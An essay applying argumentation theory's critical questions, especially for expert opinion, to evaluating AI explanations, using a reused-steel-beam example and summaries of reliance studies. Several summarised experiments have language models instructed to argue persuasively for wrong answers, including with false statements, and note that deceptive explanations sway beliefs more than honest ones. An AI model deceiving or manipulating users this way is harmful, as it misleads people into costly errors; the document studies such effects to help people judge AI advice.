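# Using critical questions from argumentation theory to evaluate persuasive AI explanations

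## What argumentation schemes are and why AI explanations call for them

Argumentation theory is the study of how people give and criticise reasons in ordinary language. One of its main tools is the argumentation scheme, a template that sets out the premises and conclusion of a common kind of everyday argument. Each scheme comes with a standard set of critical questions about the ways that kind of argument can fail. Philosophers developed the method for arguments made by people, including experts. AI systems now give a lot of expert-sounding advice and reasons for it, and the same questions might help people judge those reasons.

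Suppose an engineer designing the floor of a small workshop asks an AI assistant whether she can reuse a steel beam from a demolished warehouse. The assistant says she can. It calculates that the beam, spanning 6 metres and carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre with safety margins included, will have a maximum bending moment of 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kilonewton-metres. It says this means a stress of about 180 newtons per square millimetre for a beam of this size, and that the steel can take 275. The assistant also cites a clause of a standard on reused structural steel. It then confidently states that the beam held up a roof for forty years without visible distortion and is plainly sound.

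She can redo the arithmetic in a minute, and it is right, but the rest is harder to check. The figure of 275 is for a common modern grade of steel, and nobody has tested this beam. She does not have the standard with her. The calculation covers only bending. It leaves out whether the beam could buckle sideways and whether old bolt holes have weakened it, and an engineer who seldom works with old steel might not notice these omissions.

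An AI explanation consists of the reasons an AI system states in words for an answer or recommendation. Here, it includes the calculation, the citation and the paragraph, but not the bare "yes". The engineer can make two errors when deciding what to do with it. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, as when she installs the beam and the steel turns out to be too weak. Underreliance is rejecting an AI output that is right, as when she scraps a good beam and buys a new one. It is easy to avoid either error by committing the other. An engineer who ignores every AI answer never overrelies on one, but she also gets no benefit from the assistant.

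### Testimony and argument

The assistant has told the engineer that the beam is fit for reuse. If it had just answered "yes", her only reason to believe the claim would have been that the system said so. Philosophers call this testimony, and people get much of their knowledge of history, science and one another from it. The assistant has also given her an argument, which needs different checks from testimony because she can examine the reasons for herself, whoever offers them.

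We check testimony by checking its source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether a passer-by should believe it depends a good deal on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. He also imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes, who hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded, even though the descriptions have not changed.

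According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that she is entitled to believe what people say until something counts against it. The engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view evidence about the source can strengthen or destroy her reason to believe. She can ask how often this system is right about structural steel and what evidence it had for its answer. On the second question, her case closely resembles the blindfold example, because the assistant has no measurement of this beam's strength.

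Checking an argument means examining its premises and the step from them to the conclusion. For the beam, that means asking whether 20 kilonewtons per metre is the right load, whether the strength figure applies to this steel, and whether a pass in bending shows that the beam is fit for reuse. The source's record hardly matters to these questions. If Goldman's nine-year-old wrote out a proof and the passer-by could follow every line, the child's age would stop mattering. Likewise, a calculation that assumes the wrong grade of steel is flawed even if its source has an excellent record.

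In practice the two are hard to separate, since an argument's premises often rest on testimony. The engineer has only the assistant's word for the figure of 275, and she has the standards committee's word for the clause only as relayed by the assistant. Willard (1990) argued in *Authority* that a bracketed citation in academic prose works as an emblem of proof, and that readers are unlikely to follow it up unless something has already made them suspicious. The cited standard can affect the engineer in the same way. It looks like the most checkable part of the answer, but she is taking it on trust until she opens the document.

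So the explanation gives her more to check than a bare "yes" would, but she can check only the parts she knows enough about. For the rest she is relying on testimony again, and nothing in the text indicates which parts those are.

### Schemes, critical questions and defeasible arguments

Deductive logic is of limited use to her. In a valid deductive argument, anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion or contradict themselves. The arithmetic is deductive, but the claim about the roof is not, because a roof made with poor steel could still go forty years without visible distortion. That record is still a reason, of a kind people use all the time.

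Walton, Reed and Macagno, in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), introduce schemes with just this kind of reasoning. Helen and Bob are hiking in Banff when Bob points to some marks on the trail and says that they look like bear tracks, so a bear must have come this way. His remark fits a scheme called argument from sign:

- A is true in this situation.
- When A is true in this kind of situation, it generally indicates that B is true.
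- Therefore, B is true in this situation.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions. Pranksters might have made the tracks, so "Could somebody have faked these?" is a critical question for Bob's argument. His argument is defeasible, meaning it is acceptable for now but can be withdrawn if new information arrives. If Helen finds a pair of carved wooden paws behind a tree, Bob should withdraw his conclusion, even though the tracks still look like bear tracks. Until then, it is sensible to walk as though a bear were nearby.

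The assistant's sentence about the roof has the same form, with a straight beam in place of the tracks and sound steel in place of the bear. The matching question is what else could leave a beam straight after forty years. A light roof could, if it never loaded the beam anywhere near its limit, and then the forty years would be very little evidence that the beam could hold a workshop floor. She could arrive at that question without any metallurgy, by recognizing the sentence as an argument from sign. To answer it, she would have to find out what the old roof weighed.

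Schemes also come with rules for an exchange between two parties. As Walton and colleagues describe them, a respondent who accepts the premises of an argument that fits a scheme should provisionally accept its conclusion. If the respondent then asks one of the matching critical questions, the argument no longer holds until that question is adequately answered. These rules are less strict than deductive logic, under which anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, but stricter than ordinary doubt, which can continue indefinitely.

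The scheme closest to the engineer's position as a whole is the argument from expert opinion. In this scheme, E is an expert in the field and asserts A, so one may accept A for now. It has six critical questions, including whether E's expertise is in the right field and whether E has evidence. The engineer uses this scheme with an AI system as E when she accepts the figure of 275 because the assistant gave it. The scheme may not hold for an AI system, since it was designed with human experts in mind.

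*Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002), a conference paper on argument-mapping software, describes a ready-made list of critical questions as a memory aid, useful because people tend to defer to experts and may struggle to think of the right thing to ask. Walton (2014) adds in *On a Razor's Edge* that a layperson who questions an expert risks looking presumptuous, and that a clever arguer can exploit this. That social pressure ought to be weaker with an AI system, since a user can type a blunt question without offending anybody, but the user may still not know what to ask.

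### How appeals to authority stopped being a fallacy

For a long time, logic books treated appeals to authority as a mistake. Locke, who in 1690 named this kind of argument *ad verecundiam* (roughly, "to modesty"), did not call it a fallacy, but later writers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* suggests that he was thinking of deference to social rank more than of expertise. In 1662, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole had already warned in the *Port-Royal Logic* that a speaker's grace and fluency are not necessarily marks of truth. They seem to have had courtiers in mind, but the warning also applies to language models.

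Twentieth-century logic textbooks were uneasy about calling the appeal to authority a fallacy. Coleman's *There is no Fallacy of Arguing from Authority* compares two editions of Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*. The 1961 edition includes the appeal to authority in a chapter on informal fallacies but concedes that it is "not always strictly fallacious". By 1990 the heading had become the appeal to *inappropriate* authority. People take medicine because a doctor prescribed it and courts hear expert witnesses, and neither practice looks like a mistake in reasoning. In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin attacked the textbook treatment of fallacies in general as worn-out and dogmatic, which prompted a good deal of new work.

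An alternative already existed in Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis at Northwestern University, which described many common forms of argument and attached a set of critical questions to each. For years hardly anyone took up the approach, and the philosopher Douglas Walton later did more than anyone to develop it. In 1989 he stated six requirements that an appeal to expertise must meet to be reasonable. *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Walton, 1997) then gave this argument its own scheme and critical questions. Walton's 2008 book with Reed and Macagno collected sixty-five schemes. Lumer (2022), who criticises the approach at length, treats that book as its standard exposition.

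This changed the reader's task from spotting and rejecting appeals to authority to finding out how good each particular appeal is. Under the old treatment, the engineer would have to reject every part of the answer she could not verify, and so reject many sound beams.

Coleman and Moti Mizrahi object to the new treatment from opposite sides. Coleman thinks the inference from authority was never fallacious. When someone quotes Einstein on politics, in his view, the fault lies in the false premise that Einstein is an authority on politics. Mizrahi, whose 2013 paper Walton discusses, holds that arguments from expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true, and cites evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton objects that Mizrahi reduces the scheme to "expert E says A, therefore A" and refuses to consider any further premises. That seems a fair reply about the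 form of the argument, but it does not answer the factual point, which applies directly to AI. If a source really is little better than chance in some field, its claims there are weak evidence, however well it answers questions about itself.

Any list of schemes is also open to doubt. Groarke (2009), in *Argumentation Schemes*, a review of the 2008 book, points out that one could invent schemes indefinitely and that a single passage often fits several. The line about the roof, for example, could be an argument from sign (the beam is straight, so it is sound) or an argument from analogy (it worked there, so it will work here). The second reading prompts a different question, about how much a roof resembles a floor. A more serious problem, which Godden and Walton (2007) concede in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, is that an argument can survive all its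 critical questions and still be bad, because the questions cover only the typical ways an argument of that kind goes wrong.

### What the questions would have to achieve

Can a fixed list of questions help a person who knows less than an AI system tell a good explanation from one that merely persuades? Goldman traces a similar problem back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman asks whether novices can make justified judgements about rival experts while remaining novices. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman is more hopeful, at least about simple cases. For example, a juror who did not see the crime can still learn whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is.

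The engineer is better placed than the juror in some respects, since she knows what a bending moment is. Some of her questions are like the juror's, and she can settle them without knowing more than the assistant does. She can look up whether the clause exists and matches what the assistant reports, and she can have a laboratory test a sample of the steel. Other questions require knowledge she lacks, such as whether bending is the check that matters most for this beam. A list can prompt her to ask that question but won't help her answer it, and if she passes it on to the assistant, she will get another fluent paragraph. Making her more doubtful is also not enough, because the list would have to lead her to reject more of the unsafe beams while still accepting the sound ones.

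## How AI explanations change what people accept

An explanation helps the engineer only if it leads her to treat sound and unsafe beams differently. Suppose the engineers at a large firm ask the assistant whether 100 old beams can be reused. It says yes to all of them, but only 80 are fit for reuse. The invented numbers below show what the engineers might do after seeing only the "yes" and after reading one of two kinds of explanation.

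| What the engineers see | Sound beams accepted (of 80) | Unsafe beams accepted (of 20) | All beams accepted | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 56 | 12 | 68 | 64 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Explanation B | 58 | 4 | 62 | 74 |

Both explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 64 to 74. With explanation A, the engineers accept nearly everything. This leads to more correct decisions because most of the beams are sound, but it also leads them to install 18 unsafe beams instead of 12. With explanation B, they install only 4. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy. A study that reported only how often people followed the assistant would show trust rising with A and falling slightly with B, and readers could easily mistake A for the better one. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have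 to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

Even those two figures can mislead, because people sometimes agree with an AI system about something they already believed. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, argue that researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the AI's advice. If an engineer had already decided to use a weak beam, the mistake was hers, and the assistant only failed to correct it. Many experiments skip this step and estimate an explanation's effect by comparing how often people agree with the AI among those who read the explanation and those who did not.

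### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each. Half the participants read a short table of facts about a student and predicted whether the student would pass a course. The other half predicted whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which got between two-thirds and three-quarters of these cases right. One group saw only the prediction. Three other groups also read GPT-4o's explanation, which the researchers had requested in a neutral, persuasive or "propaganda and logical fallacies" style. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

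The explanations mostly restated facts that participants could already see. One case was a 28-year-old executive with a college degree who worked 28 hours a week. The neutral explanation predicted a high income and suggested that bonuses and stock options could make up for the short hours. The extreme version described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups, but how often people followed the AI did. Only the neutral explanations clearly raised reliance above the level for predictions alone (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). The persuasive explanations came close, with p just under 0.09, and reliance tapered off with the extreme ones, perhaps because people found them ridiculous. The researchers had instead expected reliance to rise with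 persuasiveness. The effects were small, with explanation type accounting for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI.

The AI was right most of the time, so following it more often should have raised accuracy a little. To find out why it didn't, Marusich and colleagues split the cases into right and wrong predictions. People who saw predictions alone followed the right ones noticeably more often than the wrong ones. Among people who read explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. This resembles explanation A in the invented table, but without the gain in accuracy. The pattern is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers looked for it afterwards and show it in a graph without a separate statistical test. Another exploratory result is consistent with it. About 30% of participants beat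 the AI's accuracy when they saw predictions alone, and 31% did with neutral explanations, but only 23% and 24% did in the two persuasive groups, a gap that could still be due to chance.

It is hard to see how these explanations could have exposed an error. "She has never failed a class, so she will pass this one" is an argument from sign, which here treats the student's record as a sign of how she will do. A reader can ask what might outweigh that sign, but the screen shows no information that would answer this. The explanation gives the reader a confident interpretation of weak evidence they already had.

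### When the reader can check the reasons

A second experiment had a very different result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question came with an answer from ChatGPT-5. The researchers picked the questions so that six of ChatGPT-5's answers were right and four were wrong. They counted a wrong answer as corrected only when the student rejected it and chose the right option.

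| What students saw with the question | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The ChatGPT-5 explanations both reduced underreliance and helped students catch errors. The students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. They still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers, yet they gave the explanations the highest ratings for clarity.

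The same researchers ran a similar experiment in which 100 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. Students without AI help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups that saw an AI answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding more information to the answer made no detectable difference. Students who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. A group that saw a probability for each option, from a specialised puzzle-solving network, corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers it saw. The differences in correction between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

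In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered each one three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation in words or as a heatmap. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation made them more confident, although their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped with the LSAT questions but not the visual puzzles because a written explanation is easier to check against text than against pictures. In both tasks, unlike the income predictions, everything needed to check the answer was on the screen. If an explanation says that option B contradicts the LSAT passage, the student can look at the passage. If it describes how shapes change along a row, she has to turn the description back into pictures and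 test it against the grid.

The instructions to the two models also differed, which may matter as much. For the LSAT, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option, including those it didn't choose. For the puzzles, they asked Claude for a few lines on its best choice. A student with comments on all four options can compare them, and may notice that the case against the right one is weak. If she has only a case for the AI's choice, she has to come up with the alternatives herself.

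These data can't settle the matter, as the researchers acknowledge, because the two tasks differed in other ways. The researchers used different models for them, and Claude had so much trouble counting shapes that they supplied the counts for some puzzles. The probabilities were also more useful in one task than in the other. The puzzle network often spread its probabilities over several options, which showed students that its answer was uncertain, whereas ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Pay can't explain the gap, since students earned the same amount for each correct answer in both tasks. With 20 students in each group, the size of the LSAT effect is uncertain, and a useful next experiment would repeat the LSAT task with explanations of only the chosen option.

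### Sources and contradictions

The assistant's answer about the beam came with a citation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested citations and explanations separately. The researchers showed 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants were not told which. The explanations came from GPT-4o and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine also running GPT-4o. To get a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked GPT-4o why that answer was correct, and it usually produced one.

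| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Adding sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People who saw both an explanation and sources did slightly worse than people who saw only sources, because the explanation led some of them to accept wrong answers.

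Explanations also left people with fewer questions. After a right answer with no explanation, 71.4% of participants wrote down a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28.2% after a right answer with an explanation. For wrong answers, adding an explanation reduced the figure from 65.3% to 27.6%. Explanations satisfied people about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. This matters for any method that depends on people asking questions, because readers may feel little need to ask a critical question when it would be most useful.

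Kim and colleagues' evidence that sources help readers has limits. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had not, but those who clicked had chosen to and may have been more careful anyway. The links were also real and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict Theta's wrong answers. A chatbot that invents a reference, or finds a page that repeats its mistake, would not help readers in this way. The mere presence of links also made people more confident, even in wrong answers, which fits Willard's remark about citations serving as emblems of proof.

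Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta said yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A single division shows that Brazil has only about half the continent's people. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so other features of those three questions may account for some of the gap. Still, the written explanations gave some readers a way to catch the error that a bare "yes" would not have.

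In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made evidence easier to reach by putting it one click away, on the same page as the AI's answer. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba, judged each claim true or false, and participants decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. About two-thirds of them opened both evidence documents for every claim. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they told right from wrong much better than participants in the Theta experiment did.

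Explanations made no detectable difference to either figure, but they did replace some reading of the evidence. Among people who saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that read explanations. This apparently did no harm, perhaps because enough people still looked at the documents. However, the experiment made it easy to be sceptical. Participants could always choose "Do more research" at no cost, while an engineer who wants more research has to pay for it and wait.

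### Assistants that argue for the wrong answer

The experiments so far showed people fixed text, but in a conversation the AI system can respond to the user's objections. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as it could, using false statements if necessary. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people changed their minds.

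When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, an advisor with a bad record persuaded fewer of them. In the fifth conversation, an advisor that had been right all four times before persuaded 95%, and one that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61%. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, and participants whose advisor had always been wrong trusted it as much as those whose advisor had always been right.

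Participants had been unsure about these questions. In the third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues chose a fifth question that the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The advisor argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% gave up their correct answer when the advisor had been wrong on the earlier questions, and 38% did when it had been right, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, 21% gave up their answer when the advisor had been wrong and 67% did when it had been right, so knowing that an advisor had a good record made participants more likely to accept its wrong answer.

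The same experiment compared a conversation with a single message that stated the advisor's answer without reasons. In the first four rounds, among participants who disagreed with the advisor and got no feedback, 25% accepted a right answer from the single message and 32% accepted a wrong one. In conversation, 81% accepted a right answer and 48% a wrong one. The reasons increased acceptance of both kinds of answer, but much more for right answers. This comparison was exploratory, but it resembles the LSAT result and counts against the idea that an AI system's arguments only persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

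Whether people benefit from the reasons depends on what they already know. Across all four experiments, the AI advisors persuaded people somewhat more often when arguing for the truth, and this advantage grew with the participant's confidence in their own answer. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. Nearly all of this came from people who started with the right answer and became harder to talk out of it. Similarly, the engineer would probably resist a bad argument about bending moments, but she knows little that would help her counter a bad argument about old steel.

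The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and added human advisors, who were other participants with the same instructions. Participants agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the human advisors in 65%. In the final round, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. The researchers could not confirm that the gap between these success rates is smaller for the AI, but if it is, people lose some of the help that unconvincing arguments usually give them in recognizing falsehoods.

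These advisors were instructed to persuade, so the results are roughly an upper limit on the effect of an honest mistake by an ordinary assistant. Deliberate deception may well be more effective than honest explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite Danry and colleagues (2025), who found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. One plausible reason is that a model arguing for a falsehood can use whatever details sound best, while an honest explanation is limited to the available facts.

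### Changing minds and catching errors

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Persuasion experiments measure how far people's views move, not whether people can tell when an AI system is wrong. Many political questions, and the question of whether to give to a charity, have no agreed correct answer. Persuasion can also benefit people. Jones and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An extremely persuasive system that argued only for true claims would do well on a persuasion test and would also make its users more accurate.

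Measuring error detection requires cases where the AI is right, cases where it is wrong, and a way to tell them apart. In the conversations with GPT-4.5, people accepted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. Both count as successful persuasion, but the engineer cares about the gap between them. A system that can persuade strangers to give up their money can presumably persuade a tired engineer to accept a beam, so persuasion research does show how much is at stake if that gap is small.

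### Why people accept wrong answers

Researchers have two main accounts of overreliance. The first is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Someone who gives reasons usually knows something, so an answer that comes with reasons seems trustworthy, and the reader doesn't examine the reasons themselves. The second is that people decide whether checking is worth the effort, and often it isn't.

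*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) applies the first account to visible chains of thought, the text that a reasoning model generates on the way to its final answer. Chatbots often show users a summary of this text, or just a label such as "analysing". They argue that the text encourages people to see the system as a mind to which they could hand over a decision, because it looks like a person working through a problem, with remarks about reconsidering an assumption or weighing the evidence. AI's reputation for superior intelligence then gives people a reason to hand the decision over. Whether the text reports how the model reached its answer is a separate problem, discussed later with faithful explanations.

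This is an argument, not an experiment, and Lack and colleagues say that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. They still want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, which seems too strong. Without reasons, the LSAT students would have corrected fewer errors, and nobody would have seen the figures for Brazil. The advice makes more sense for cases like the income predictions, where the reasons gave people nothing to check.

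Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) offer the second account. Casolin and colleagues describe them as objecting that if explanations stopped people from using their judgement, it would be hard to understand why explanations between people are so often helpful. They proposed that users weigh the time and effort of checking against the risk of accepting a mistake. In five studies, they found that explanations could reduce overreliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used explanations more when better performance paid more.

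Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the probability that the check would catch the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and c is the cost of the check. Suppose the engineer thinks that one such answer in ten is wrong, that a laboratory test would catch nine out of ten weak beams, and that a failed floor would cost £50,000. The test is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × £50,000 = £4,500 to her, so she should have it done if it costs £400. Someone answering a trivia question for a few pence has too little to lose to justify checking three websites.

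Under the formula, both accounts can be right. A good explanation lowers c or raises d by showing the reader where to look. But any fluent explanation may also lower her estimate of p, whether or not the AI has become more reliable, and then she will check less. The LSAT explanations seem to have worked mainly in the first way, and the income explanations almost certainly worked only in the second. Without feedback, a wrong estimate of p can last a long time. In the second experiment with GPT-4.5, participants whose advisor had been wrong in all four opening conversations rated its error frequency at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, no higher than the rating from those whose advisor had been wrong half the time.

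Later experiments give the cost account mixed support. In Kim and colleagues' study, people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. Far more people read the evidence when Warren and colleagues put it on the same page, as the account predicts, although the two tasks differed in many other ways. Casolin and colleagues' results from 274 people are harder to reconcile with the account. They compared AI advice without explanations to advice that came with the features most important to the prediction, with similar examples, or with both. No kind of explanation improved reliance. Examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them accepted more of its wrong advice, so an explanation can apparently be easy to follow without helping people check the answer.

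In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged every click, scroll and keystroke as 77 people used GPT-4 to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in GPT-4's responses. People who kept the errors out of their work tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted. Those who let the errors through more often skipped that first reading and copied whole sections at once. These are correlations, and careful people may simply be more likely both to work this way and to catch errors. Some of the people who were misled had been attentive enough to hesitate over a false statement and ask GPT-4 a follow-up question about it, but they then used the statement anyway.

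## How the critical questions for expert opinion work

An argument from expert opinion has two premises: E is an expert in a field that includes A, and E asserts A. Accepting A on these premises relies on the unstated generalisation that experts are usually right about their own field. Walton's six critical questions help a listener check whether the premises are true and whether the case might be an exception to the generalisation.

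### The six questions

*Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument* (Walton and Gordon, 2005) uses an example from a criminal trial. A medical examiner says that tissue from the crime scene matches the suspect's DNA. Suppose the prosecutor wants the jury to accept this on the examiner's authority. A juror who can't read a DNA profile could still ask about the following things.

| Question | What it asks | Error it catches |
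|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How much does E know? | Treating a famous or titled person as an expert |
| Field | Does A belong to the field E knows? | Stretching real expertise to cover another subject |
| Opinion | What exactly did E say, and does A follow from it? | Misquoting or overstating an expert |
| Trustworthiness | Is E a reliable person? | Believing an expert who is biased, dishonest or careless |
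| Consistency | Do other experts agree with A? | Mistaking one expert's view for the view of the field |
| Backup evidence | What evidence does E have for A? | Accepting a guess because an expert made it |

To judge the examiner's expertise, the juror would want to know whether she is a doctor, whether she specialises in forensic work and how many such cases she has handled. It would be a bad sign if the prosecutor had picked her because she often appears on television.

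The field question helps identify cases where someone relies on an expert outside their field. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* gives an example from a logic textbook. A family doctor named Bradshaw states that certain exotic atoms are the key to nuclear fusion at room temperature, and someone concludes that this must be true because Dr Bradshaw is an expert physician. The mistake can be harder to spot in court, where an examiner who knows a great deal about causes of death may know little about how often two people's DNA profiles match.

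The opinion question is about whether the person reporting the expert's words has done so accurately. Suppose the examiner wrote only that her test could not rule the suspect out. That might be true of thousands of people, so a prosecutor who tells the jury that the samples "match" has overstated her finding.

To check consistency, the juror would ask whether a second laboratory got the same result. To check backup evidence, she would ask what the examiner's opinion is based on. A good answer would be profiles of the two samples, rather than long experience and a strong feeling about the case.

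Trustworthiness has three sub-questions, on bias, honesty and conscientiousness. A biased expert doesn't present both sides in a balanced way. The same textbook gives the example of a tobacco company chairman who told the US Congress that tobacco was not addictive, when admitting otherwise could have led to regulation that ruined his company. Bias can also be less obvious. Walton (2007), in *Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law*, notes that lawyers often criticise paid expert witnesses as hired guns, but that experts who select their evidence or slant their testimony towards the side that pays them may be more common than outright mouthpieces. An honest expert says what she believes to be true, and a conscientious one takes care to collect enough information. An honest, impartial examiner could still mislead the jury by testing only one stain out of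 five.

Some of these questions repeat the premises. The field question, for example, repeats the premise that E is an expert in a field that includes A. Bart Verheij, who studies artificial intelligence and law, argued that such questions are redundant, since any argument needs true premises. That is a good reason to leave them out of a computer program. Walton and Gordon explain the overlap by noting that the list mixes the conditions an argument must meet with advice on how to criticise it. Even a redundant question can be useful advice for a juror, who may need reminding to check a premise that everyone else has taken for granted.

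### Rebutters and undercutters

It matters how a bad answer to a critical question weakens the argument. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, from undercutters, which are reasons to think the premises do not support the conclusion. An undercut conclusion may still be true.

In Pollock's example, someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. Red light can make a white object look red, so the object's appearance no longer supports her conclusion. But red objects look red in red light too, so she hasn't learned that this one is some other colour. The red light is an undercutter. If she took the object outside and it looked white in daylight, she would have a rebutter.

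In the trial, a second laboratory's finding that the samples differ would be a rebutter. If the jurors learned that the examiner had never opened the sample, that would be an undercutter. They should then return to whatever they believed before she testified, without counting her failure as evidence that the samples differ.

The engineer with the old steel beam would also need to tell the two apart. If she discovers that the warehouse roof was very light, this undercuts the argument that the beam must be sound because it stayed straight for forty years. That argument no longer justifies installing the beam, but she has no reason to scrap it either, so she should have it tested. A test showing that the steel is too weak would be a rebutter and would give her a reason to scrap the beam.

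Walton shows with an example how rebutters and undercutters interact when experts disagree. Bob and Bill are experts in the same field. Bob asserts A, Bill denies it, and each gives evidence. Their arguments rebut each other, and a listener who finds them equally strong has no reason to prefer either. Then somebody shows that Bill has lied in the past. This undercuts Bill's argument, so Bob's prevails, although Bob has said nothing new.

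### Who has to produce the evidence

Suppose the defence lawyer asks the medical examiner, "Are you honest?" and gives no reason for asking. It would be odd if the question alone made her testimony worthless. But if the lawyer asks what evidence she has and she can't point to any, the jury should stop relying on her, even though the lawyer hasn't proved anything.

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, describe two theories of what happens when someone asks a critical question. Under the "shifting burden" theory, the argument fails unless the person who made it answers. Under the "backup evidence" theory, the argument stands until the questioner supports the question with evidence. The first theory gives the wrong result when the lawyer asks about honesty, and the second does when he asks about evidence.

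Both theories are about the burden of proof, which here means the duty to produce evidence on a point or lose that point. This duty can pass back and forth during an exchange. Lawyers distinguish it from the burden of persuasion, which stays with one side. For example, a prosecutor must persuade the jury that the defendant is guilty, even if the defence has to prove smaller points along the way.

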